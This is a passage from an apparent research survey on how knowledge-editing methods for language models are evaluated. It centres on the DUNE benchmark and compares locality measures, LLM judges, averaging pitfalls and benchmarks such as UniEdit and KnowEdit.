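Better measures can also reveal differences between methods with similar scores. On CounterFact, MEMIT and AlphaEdit had almost the same usual locality score, 87.7 and 87.2 percent, but their divergences were 0.43 and 0.63. On zsRE, AlphaEdit scored slightly higher with teacher forcing, but its divergence was also higher, at 0.92 compared with MEMIT's 0.59. These results don't overturn AlphaEdit's earlier advantage over MEMIT in locality, which came from edits made in sequence. Here the edits were made all at once, so AlphaEdit couldn't benefit from the term that protects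 earlier edits.

Comparing probabilities also has weaknesses. Liu and colleagues look only at the first token after the question, so they miss damage that appears later in an answer. If a model begins with "The actor" instead of "Hugo", the divergence counts this as a change, even though the model may still name Hugo Weaving. Mitchell and colleagues, who used this divergence to train MEND in 2021, explain that an exact value for whole answers would require a sum over all possible answers, so they approximated it along the words of the dataset's answer. *KLOD* (2026) uses a similar approximation to measure drift after 3,000 edits, which reintroduces teacher forcing. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports the divergence and the top-k overlap alongside the older locality scores.

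### Probing beyond the dataset

All these measures still depend on locality queries that someone has written. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Beyond Local Edits* with a benchmark called EVK-Bench. They convert 2,000 CounterFact prompts into the model's input vectors and add random noise to the vectors for the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. This gives 6,000 inputs that lie near an edited fact but don't correspond to any actual sentence.

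Such inputs have no right answer, so the benchmark measures change. The edited and unedited models process the same input, and the software compares their internal vectors h′ and h at the last token:

cos(h, h′) = h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

A value of 1, reported as 100, means that the two vectors point in the same direction. A second score is based on the same comparison for 5,000 ordinary prompts that relate to the edited facts but have no single correct continuation. For GPT-2 XL edited with AlphaEdit, 99.6 percent of the edits succeeded, but the two stability scores were 67.7 and 75.6. On Llama 3 8B, the stability scores were 83.3 and 74.0.

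The low scores show that edits change more of the model than the usual queries detect, but some of that change may be desirable. A good edit should carry over to rewordings of the edited prompt, and an input that differs only slightly from that prompt resembles a rewording. EVK-Bench counts this carry-over as instability, and an editor that did nothing would score 100. So the benchmark is more useful for comparing two editors with similar success rates than for judging one editor alone.

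### What this means for DUNE

DUNE avoids several of these faults. Its queries differ from the edits and come with instructions, and the models write their own answers. Akyürek and colleagues ask for only a letter or a number, so scoring doesn't require supplying earlier words of the answer or giving credit for part of a name. But this format leaves out anything the model might have added, much as truncation does. An edited model could choose the pig as the heart donor and, if allowed to continue, add that the operation took place in Boston.

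Fixed answer options distort scores in other ways besides allowing lucky guesses. They help retrieval when the correct option repeats the edit, but for a weight editor such as RLEdit, choosing the correct answer was harder than producing it. A multiple-choice score could therefore exaggerate the gap between retrieval and weight editing, though perhaps less so in DUNE, where the wrong options are not usually the model's old answers.

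DUNE's locality score also depends on a dataset's answers, but Akyürek and colleagues compare it with the model's accuracy before editing. This removes much of the problem with zsRE, since a question the model got wrong both before and after the edit can't lower the score. Changes can still cancel out. If an edit spoiled 30 of the 600 science answers and corrected 30 others, accuracy would stay the same, even though 60 answers had changed.

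### Can one scoring rule serve every kind of edit?

Exact matching works for sums if it ignores commas and spaces. Scoring by the share of matching tokens does not, because a wrong total can still score highly. If each digit is a token, a model that answers 4,194 instead of 4,104 scores 75 percent. For facts, the scoring rule should accept both "MIT" and the full name. Answers about principles vary even more, unless the test offers fixed options, and the best answer to a question about a norm may be to refuse to choose.

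Comparing probabilities can measure locality for all four kinds of edit, because it doesn't require a right answer. It can't show whether an edit succeeded, since a large change may be for better or worse. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

Using a language model as judge is the only one of these scoring rules that can assess free-text answers about facts, sums, principles and norms. Yang and colleagues report that their judge's scores agreed with human judgments better than exact-match scores did. Gu and colleagues are more doubtful. Without parallel processing, the judge in their tests would have taken 651 minutes, compared with less than two for exact matching. Its verdicts also depend on how its instructions are worded. It may have to compare an expected answer of fewer than five tokens with an output of up to 512, which can bias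 the result.

Switching from exact matching to the judge raised AlphaEdit's reported score from 78.0 to 84.4 percent but lowered RLEdit's from 72.5 to 58.9 percent. The judge probably accepted synonyms from the model edited with AlphaEdit and penalized repetition or later errors from the one edited with RLEdit.

The judge's instructions matter even more when the edit is a norm. Suppose a model answers DUNE's question about the man and the woman at the gym with "Men are stronger on average, but nobody can tell from this." The answer would pass if the judge were told to accept any answer that declines to choose between the two people, but fail if the judge were told to reject any answer that mentions the average. Both instructions are reasonable readings of the edit.

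## The case for one benchmark across kinds of edit

A benchmark that covers every kind of edit has to score norms next to sums, news and scientific principles. Akyürek and colleagues think this is worth the trouble, and conclude that "tasks previously regarded as separate can now be addressed simultaneously". Their paper doesn't number its premises, but the argument comes down to four:

1. Users need many kinds of change to a model's answers.
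2. A sentence can express all of them.
3. Success with one kind of edit does not predict success with another.
4. Some damage appears only when the same system faces several kinds.

If these claims are true, researchers should evaluate the kinds of edit together. The claims about users and sentences show only that a joint test is possible, so the case for preferring it to separate tests depends mostly on the claims about prediction and damage.

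### Requests and sentences

The DUNE paper supports the claim that users need many kinds of edit with a list of known faults in language models, including wrong facts, faulty reasoning, arithmetic errors, unsafe output and prejudice. The research it cites shows that models have these faults, but not how often users want each one fixed, and DUNE's four kinds of edit suit questions with short, fixed answers. In notes published with the data, Akyürek and colleagues also count new words, new procedures and requests to avoid certain words as edits, but the benchmark doesn't test them as separate kinds. Users probably need many kinds of edit, though perhaps not these four in particular.

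Even some researchers who use DUNE have disputed the claim about sentences. In *InComeS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested their editing method on three of DUNE's four kinds of edit. They left out arithmetic because they consider an equation neither natural language nor a complete instruction. But an equation is easy to write as a sentence, such as "54 times 76 equals 4,104". A more serious limit is that a sentence can state an edit without settling its scope, as with the edit about drug use. Leaving out arithmetic also removes the kind of edit on which the ranking of the methods tested in DUNE changed most clearly.

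### Does success with one kind predict success with another?

The best-known evidence in DUNE is that the ranking of two methods reverses from one kind of edit to another. With Flan-T5-XXL, BM25 retrieval beat SERAC by 57 points on new information but lost by 30 points on arithmetic. The table gives results for all five parts of the benchmark. The bias figures are percentages of stereotyped answers, so lower is better.

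| Part of DUNE | Before editing | BM25 | SERAC | Gold edit in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information | 37.4 | 96.2 | 39.2 | 98.5 |
| Scientific principles | 79.8 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 85.6 |
| Arithmetic | 8.6 | 13.5 | 43.9 | 95.5 |
| Bias, split I | 61.1 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 78.6 |
| Bias, split II | 27.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.8 |

The same reversal occurs with other models. BM25 won on new information for all eight models in the comparison, and SERAC won on arithmetic for six of them. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two methods tied on arithmetic because neither improved on the unedited models.

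Akyürek and colleagues' explanation would weaken this evidence. If SERAC did badly on news because its classifier was trained on the previous year's events, the reversal reflects a mismatch in training data and is little evidence of a difference between news and sums themselves.

Two later results make some mismatch plausible. Chen and colleagues, who built the UniEdit benchmark, trained SERAC on one subject and tested it on others. It did best on the subject it was trained on and fairly well on closely related ones, such as biology after training on chemistry. Li and colleagues trained SERAC on the factual datasets zsRE and CounterFact. With Qwen2.5 7B, it raised portability on a set of altered Wikidata facts from 21.5 to 51.1 percent. On DUNE, the same method gained one point on new information and lost more than two on science.

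But a one-year difference seems too small to explain the whole failure on news, since the training and test events came in the same format. The amount of training data may matter as much. DUNE's training set has 564 arithmetic questions but only 211 about news, which gave the classifier fewer examples of how an event is paired with a question. More news examples might have brought SERAC close to BM25 on news and removed the reversal.

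The premise does not depend on the reversal, because BM25 also performs unevenly across kinds of edit and has no training data to mismatch. With Flan-T5-XXL, it achieved 96 percent of the gold edit's improvement on new information and 6 percent on arithmetic. The gold edit results are stronger evidence, since they involve neither training nor a search. When given the right sentence every time, the same model gained 61 points on news but became 17.5 points more biased on split I.

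The premise is still too sweeping. Ranking the four editing methods (fine-tuning, embeddings, SERAC and BM25) separately on each part of DUNE gives a rough measure of how well one part predicts another. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

On new information, the order for Flan-T5-XXL is BM25, embeddings, SERAC, fine-tuning. On arithmetic, it is SERAC, BM25, embeddings, fine-tuning. The differences are 1 for BM25, 1 for embeddings, 2 for SERAC and 0 for fine-tuning, so

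ρ = 1 − 6 × (1 + 1 + 4 + 0) / (4 × 15) = 0.4

| New information compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Scientific principles | 1.0 |
| Bias, split II | 0.8 |
| Arithmetic | 0.4 |
| Bias, split I | 0.0 |

DUNE's results cover only four methods and one model, so they can't support a general law. They do suggest that a good test of news would have been enough to pick the right method for science too. In both, the difficulty is finding a sentence that shares rare words with the question. Arithmetic and split I have their own difficulties, so a benchmark needs to include them separately. It may not need a separate part for everything people would call a different kind of edit.

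### Does damage appear only across kinds?

Akyürek and colleagues see a trade-off between making an edit work and leaving other answers unchanged. BM25, the best method for news and science, generally hurt performance on locality queries, as did almost every method on bias.

This is good evidence for including locality queries, but weaker evidence for mixing kinds of edit. A benchmark with only news edits could have revealed the same problem with BM25 by including questions about older events, and one with only bias edits could have revealed the harm to factual questions about groups.

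One experiment varied how many stored edits were placed in SERAC's prompt. On arithmetic, SERAC improved with up to four edits, but more did not help. On new information, its accuracy fell slightly as the number grew. Testing either kind of edit alone would hide this conflict. For example, a developer who tuned the system only on arithmetic would choose four edits and miss the small loss on new information.

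Researchers find larger effects when they edit one kind of knowledge and test another. This is how Ren and colleagues found the collapse in mathematics after ROME's factual edits, and how Halevy and colleagues found the rise in sexism after edits to people's gender. A check limited to unrelated facts would have shown some damage in both cases, but little about its form. Both studies support using a broad range of test questions, but neither required a broad range of edits, because each began with edits of a single type.

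DUNE gives little evidence on whether different kinds of edit interfere with each other. The fine-tuned models learned all the kinds together. After this training, Flan-T5-XXL did worse on news and on split I and slightly better on arithmetic. Training on arithmetic may have hurt its performance on news, but training on news alone might have done just as badly, and Akyürek and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

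It is unclear which edits the retrieval memory held. The paper says that "all edits" went into it, which could mean all 951 or only those in the part being tested. The published data keeps each of the five parts in its own file, with a second file for its locality queries. BM25's results on arithmetic suggest that the memory mixed edits from different parts. If it had held only equations, a word problem could have matched them only on numbers, and BM25 should have found the right equation more than 6 percent of the time. But the rate could also be low because the software failed to match "$54" with "54". The gold-edit condition did not mix edits, since each prompt contained only the edit that its question tested.

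With DUNE, an evaluator can run the stronger test by loading every edit, asking every question and comparing the results with those for one kind of edit at a time. The premise about damage is well supported for test questions but still open for edits.

### Objections to a joint benchmark

#### A shared format is not a shared task

DUNE stores a sum and a warning about prejudice in the same format, but a model has to use them differently. It can copy the answer to a sum, whereas it has to apply the principle behind a warning to a new case, and it mustn't copy the phrase "the woman" from a warning about women. On this view, DUNE is a collection of separate tests that share a file format.

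A defender of a single benchmark can answer that users send all their corrections to one system, which has to work out what to do with each. Separate tests leave out this task. DUNE leaves out much of it too, because Akyürek and colleagues gave the models different instructions for each part, which helped the models recognise what sort of question they faced. To test this ability, a benchmark would need to use the same instruction throughout.

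#### An average can hide a failure

DUNE reports each part separately, so the objection applies more to how others use it. Li and colleagues, for example, report an average. The table shows their results for single edits to the version of Qwen3 8B that wasn't trained as an assistant. Their method, InComeS, compresses each edit into the internal vectors of one added token, which the model can use when it processes a question.

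| Condition | New information | Scientific principles | Bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83.0 | 86.6 | 31.1 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 78.2 | 75.4 | 56.4 | 70.0 |
| LoRA | 71.2 | 70.0 | 43.2 | 61.5 |
| MEMIT | 81.3 | 80.5 | 49.7 | 70.5 |
| Edit in the prompt | 83.1 | 81.1 | 45.5 | 69.9 |
| InComeS | 83.2 | 85.4 | 64.0 | 77.4 |

The average rose for every method except LoRA, but almost all of this apparent progress came from the bias column. No method improved on the unedited model in science, and the largest gain on news was 0.2 points. MEMIT, for example, made the model worse at news and science but still raised its average by 3.6 points.

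Li and colleagues don't state whether a higher bias score is better or worse. They average it with accuracy, which treats higher as better, but in DUNE's original scoring a higher score means more stereotyped answers. If their column used the original scale, each bias score should be subtracted from 100 before averaging. The unedited model would then average 79.5, MEMIT 70.7 and InComeS 68.2, and every method in the table would have made the model worse. They more likely reversed the scale before averaging. Even so, a single overall figure is a poor way to compare editors when one unstated convention could change the result from success to failure.

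Reporting results is safe only if each kind of edit keeps its own scale. Averaging each method's share of the possible improvement fails on split I, though it looks fairer, because the gold edit there made Flan-T5-XXL more biased and the "possible improvement" is therefore negative. SERAC, which reduced bias by 11.7 points, would score 11.7 / −17.5, or about −67 percent, while BM25, which slightly increased bias, would get a small positive score.

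#### DUNE never tested ROME or MEMIT

In 2023 it was fair to complain that the best-known weight editors were missing, but the table above includes some results for MEMIT. For single edits, MEMIT did slightly worse than putting the edit in the prompt, on both news and science. Someone must have fitted each sentence to MEMIT's format, which may have lowered its accuracy. ROME is still missing from the results on DUNE, but given how it did on events and long series of edits elsewhere, there is little reason to expect it would change the conclusion.

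#### The questions are not a given model's mistakes

People edit a model to fix something it got wrong, but DUNE gives every model the same questions, including ones it already answers correctly. Before any edit, GPT-4 failed about 386 of the questions on news, 184 on science and 107 on arithmetic. That is about 677 out of 3,573, so GPT-4 needed no correction on more than four fifths of the questions.

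The QAEdit benchmark avoids this by testing each model only on questions it has failed, so the test differs somewhat between models. Questions that a model can already answer are also useful, because they can show when an edit makes a right answer wrong. For example, at least 281 of GPT-4's right answers on news must have become wrong when the search by embeddings supplied unsuitable edits. A test made up only of questions GPT-4 had failed would have started at a score of zero and could not have shown this loss. A benchmark could include both kinds of question and report corrections and lost right answers separately.

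#### The questions get easier as models improve

DUNE's news dates from 2022 and appears in the training data of newer models, and an edit can hardly add information that a model has already learned. In tests by Li and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B answered 56.9 percent of the news questions correctly without any edit, Qwen2.5 7B 63.4 percent and Qwen3 8B 83.0 percent. These figures are only roughly comparable with GPT-4's 61.4 percent in 2023, because the set-up differed from DUNE's original one.

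As a benchmark ages, its news and arithmetic questions quickly stop being useful tests, while its bias questions still leave plenty of room for change. The overall score therefore depends more and more on bias, as it did for Qwen3 8B, even if the formula stays the same. Evaluators can replace old news using a program like the one behind WikiBigEdit. They can also use invented events, or rules such as the shop's rounding policy, which no model can have learned in advance. These changes would replace the questions but keep the design, so ageing is a much stronger objection to DUNE's 2023 data than to joint testing.

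### Other ways for a benchmark to be broad

Several later benchmarks are also presented as unified or comprehensive, but they are broad in different ways. A benchmark can cover many subjects, types of test question or kinds of edit, and being broad in one of these ways doesn't make it broad in the others.

#### UniEdit: many subjects and questions, one kind of edit

UniEdit contains about 311,000 entries from 25 domains, ranging from natural science to the humanities. Every edit is a triple. Chen and colleagues started with 113.7 million Wikidata entities and reduced them to 29.9 million, mainly by dropping those that lacked an English label or a useful description. They then used keywords from GPT-4 to find entities for each domain.

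A plain random sample would contain many near-duplicates, so the program makes an entity e less likely to enter the sample if it resembles those already chosen. Its weight is

w(e) = f(e) / γ^ψ(e, S)

Here f(e) reflects how relevant the entity is to the domain, S is the set chosen so far, ψ adds up the similarity between e and the members of S, and γ is a constant. If γ is 2 and two equally relevant candidates have total similarities of 1 and 3, their weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so the one less similar to the entities already chosen is four times as likely to be chosen next. The program selects up to 30,000 entities per domain this way and picks a random triple about each.

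A second procedure, Neighborhood Multi-hop Chain Sampling, produces the test questions. Suppose the edit is (Leo XIV, birthplace, Chicago). The program looks for neighbouring triples, such as (Chicago, state, Illinois), joins them into a chain, and chooses one item in the chain as the answer. If it chooses Illinois, the question asks in which state Leo XIV was born. If it chooses Chicago, the question can combine two facts and ask which city is both the pope's birthplace and the site of the Willis Tower. The program avoids chains that pass through a fact with several values, such as Leo XIV's citizenship, since he has two.

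Any chain that contains the whole edit gives a generality question. A chain that contains only part of it, such as Chicago without the pope, gives a locality question. The language model DeepSeek-V3 turned the chains into sentences, and the team then ran automatic checks and had people evaluate the data. This procedure can produce most of the question types from earlier benchmarks, and combinations that none of them had. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

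| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 | 65.2 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 | 74.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 | 79.3 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 | 83.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 | 87.5 |
| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 | 88.0 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 89.0 |

GRACE is another example of how an average can hide a weakness. It scored 83.9 overall, although its generality was practically the same as the unedited model's. The unedited model averages 65.2 because an unchanged model gets full marks for locality. Fine-tuning and SERAC differ by less than two points on average, even though one protects other answers better and the other extends the edit much further.

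The editors' reliability hardly varied between subjects. On generality, they all showed much the same pattern, scoring higher in the natural sciences and humanities than in the social and applied sciences. Chen and colleagues suggest that models were trained on more text about the stronger subjects. The shared pattern suggests that an editor's success in one subject is a fairly good guide to its success in another. Adding subjects to a benchmark may therefore help less in choosing an editor than adding a kind of edit that poses a new difficulty.

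Harder questions did reveal differences between the editors. Generality usually fell when a question combined several requirements, such as a reversed relation, an alias and an extra step. Locality often didn't fall, and sometimes rose, perhaps because a longer question has less in common with the edit. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues also focus mainly on the breadth of questions. They sort existing benchmarks into those that mostly check facts and side effects, those that apply logical rules and those that use long documents. They note that logical rules take a lot of work to write.

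#### KnowEdit: inserting, modifying and erasing

KnowEdit comes from Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, and classifies edits by what they do to a piece of knowledge k:

Insertion: ∅ → k

Modification: k → k′

Erasure: k → ∅

The symbol ∅ stands for no knowledge. Modification covers correcting an error and, for testing, replacing a truth with a falsehood. The benchmark combines six datasets.

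| Dataset | Operation | Content | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData recent | Insertion | Recent facts | 1,266 |
| ZsRE | Modification | Factual questions | 1,230 |
| WikiBio | Modification | Invented claims in model output | 1,392 |
| WikiData counterfact | Modification | Deliberately false facts | 885 |
| ConvSent | Modification | Sentiment towards a topic | 800 |
| Sanitation | Erasure | Unwanted information | 80 |

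KnowEdit covers more kinds of edit than UniEdit and includes two that DUNE lacks. ConvSent covers attitudes to a topic, which are close to preferences, and Sanitation covers information that a model should no longer reveal. But only 80 of the 5,653 test items are for erasure, so a combined score that weighted every item equally would barely change if every erasure failed.

The two benchmarks also classify the same request differently. Zhang and colleagues mention removing bias as a use of erasure, whereas DUNE treats it as adding a statement about what is wrong. The choice affects the test, because a model that had erased a stereotype would no longer associate women with weakness, while one that followed DUNE's statement might keep the association but not apply it to the two people at the gym. Both models would answer most of DUNE's bias questions the same way.

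#### Kinds of harmful edit

Among these benchmarks, the closest 2026 counterpart to DUNE is EditRisk-Bench, introduced in *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026). It has the opposite purpose, because it tests edits that an attacker might make. It puts misinformation, bias and safety violations into one format and runs each editing method through the same procedure. The bias part has 127 items on race, gender, religion, sexual orientation and disability. Some questions need one reasoning step and others need several, to show how far an inserted claim spreads through a model's reasoning.

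This joint test of several kinds of edit suggests that the idea behind DUNE is still useful. The test can't replace DUNE, because inserting a prejudice is a different task from correcting one. In the stereotype experiments, editing methods could easily make one sentence more probable but had trouble getting a model to follow a norm. A method could therefore be dangerous when used by an attacker but of little use to a developer trying to undo the attack.

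The next table compares the benchmarks in all three respects. EditEverything is the collection of long answers made for AnyEdit.

| Benchmark | Subjects | Test questions | Kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE | News, school science, sums, prejudice | Short questions, no combined edits | Four |
| UniEdit | 25 domains | Ten or so types and their combinations | One: triples |
| KnowEdit | Mostly encyclopaedic facts, plus sentiment | Vary between its six datasets | Three operations |
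| EditEverything | Mathematics, code, chemistry, news, poetry | The original question, rewordings and parts | One: a long answer |
| EditRisk-Bench | Misinformation, prejudice, safety | One step or several | Three, all harmful |

### Separate tests with one scoring protocol

The main alternative to a joint benchmark is to keep a specialised test for each kind of edit and standardise everything else. Researchers would test every method on the same models, with the same numbers of edits and the same rules for generating and judging answers. Specialists could still decide what counts as a good answer about a disease, a sum or a stereotype, without having to fit all three into one format.

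The results on DUNE show why the scoring protocol matters at least as much as the data. In 2023, placing the gold edit in the prompt raised Llama 2 7B Chat's score on news from 39.9 to 90.2 percent. When Li and colleagues placed a single edit in the prompt for Qwen2.5 7B, the score went from 63.4 to 65.8 percent. A newer model of the same size, given the relevant text, should have done far better. It may not have been trained to follow instructions, or the two teams may have scored answers differently. In either case, the two papers' results aren't meaningfully comparable, even though they used the same edits and questions.

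Ren and colleagues took facts, events and mathematics problems from separate datasets with different formats, but used a single judge to assess all the answers about edits. They could therefore see that AlphaEdit performed much worse on events than on single facts.

Much current research already uses separate tests, though not always with a common protocol. *DynEdit* (2026) reports results on EditEverything and three other benchmarks, which cover long invented texts, false triples, and questions with several steps. *ManiEdit* (2026) uses a similar set, including the free-text form of AKEW. Neither set includes bias correction. Such gaps are the main weakness of letting each team choose its own tests, since developers can pick tests that suit their method and skip a kind of edit on which it would fail.

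Separate datasets also have gaps that a planned benchmark would avoid. UnKEBench had edits and rewordings but no unrelated questions, so *UltraEdit* (2025) used 1,000 long texts from AKEW in their place. The same paper left out KnowEdit and QAEdit because they were too small for its very long series of edits. DUNE, with 951 edits, is smaller still. Specialised tests can grow to hundreds of thousands of items when the facts come from a database, but nobody has a comparable source of well-judged norms. If one benchmark gave every kind of edit an equal share, each part could be only as large as the one that is hardest to write.

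What separate tests can't measure, if each starts from a fresh copy of the model, is interference between kinds. That gap is easy to close without merging the datasets. Let A(j | i) be the score on tests of kind j when only edits of kind i are active, and let A(j | none) be the unedited model's score. The damage that one kind of edit does to another is

D(i → j) = A(j | none) − A(j | i)

For 100 factual edits and the mathematics tests, the results of Ren and colleagues give a damage of 53.5 points for ROME and 0.4 for AlphaEdit. A second measure compares a kind of edit on its own with the same edits in a mixed system:

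I(j) = A(j | j) − A(j | all)

If SERAC answered 40 percent of word problems correctly with only equations in its memory, and 30 percent after someone added news and warnings about bias, the loss, I, would be 10 points. For scores where lower is better, such as DUNE's bias score, both signs have to be reversed. A mixed system also holds more edits. Adding the same number of extra equations instead would show how much of the loss comes from size alone.

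These measures would test the premise about damage directly, and DUNE's data already suits them. Covering its four kinds of edit would take six runs: one without edits, one for each kind alone, and one with all four together. At 10,129 queries a run, each method and model would have to produce about 61,000 short answers, plus those for the control on size.
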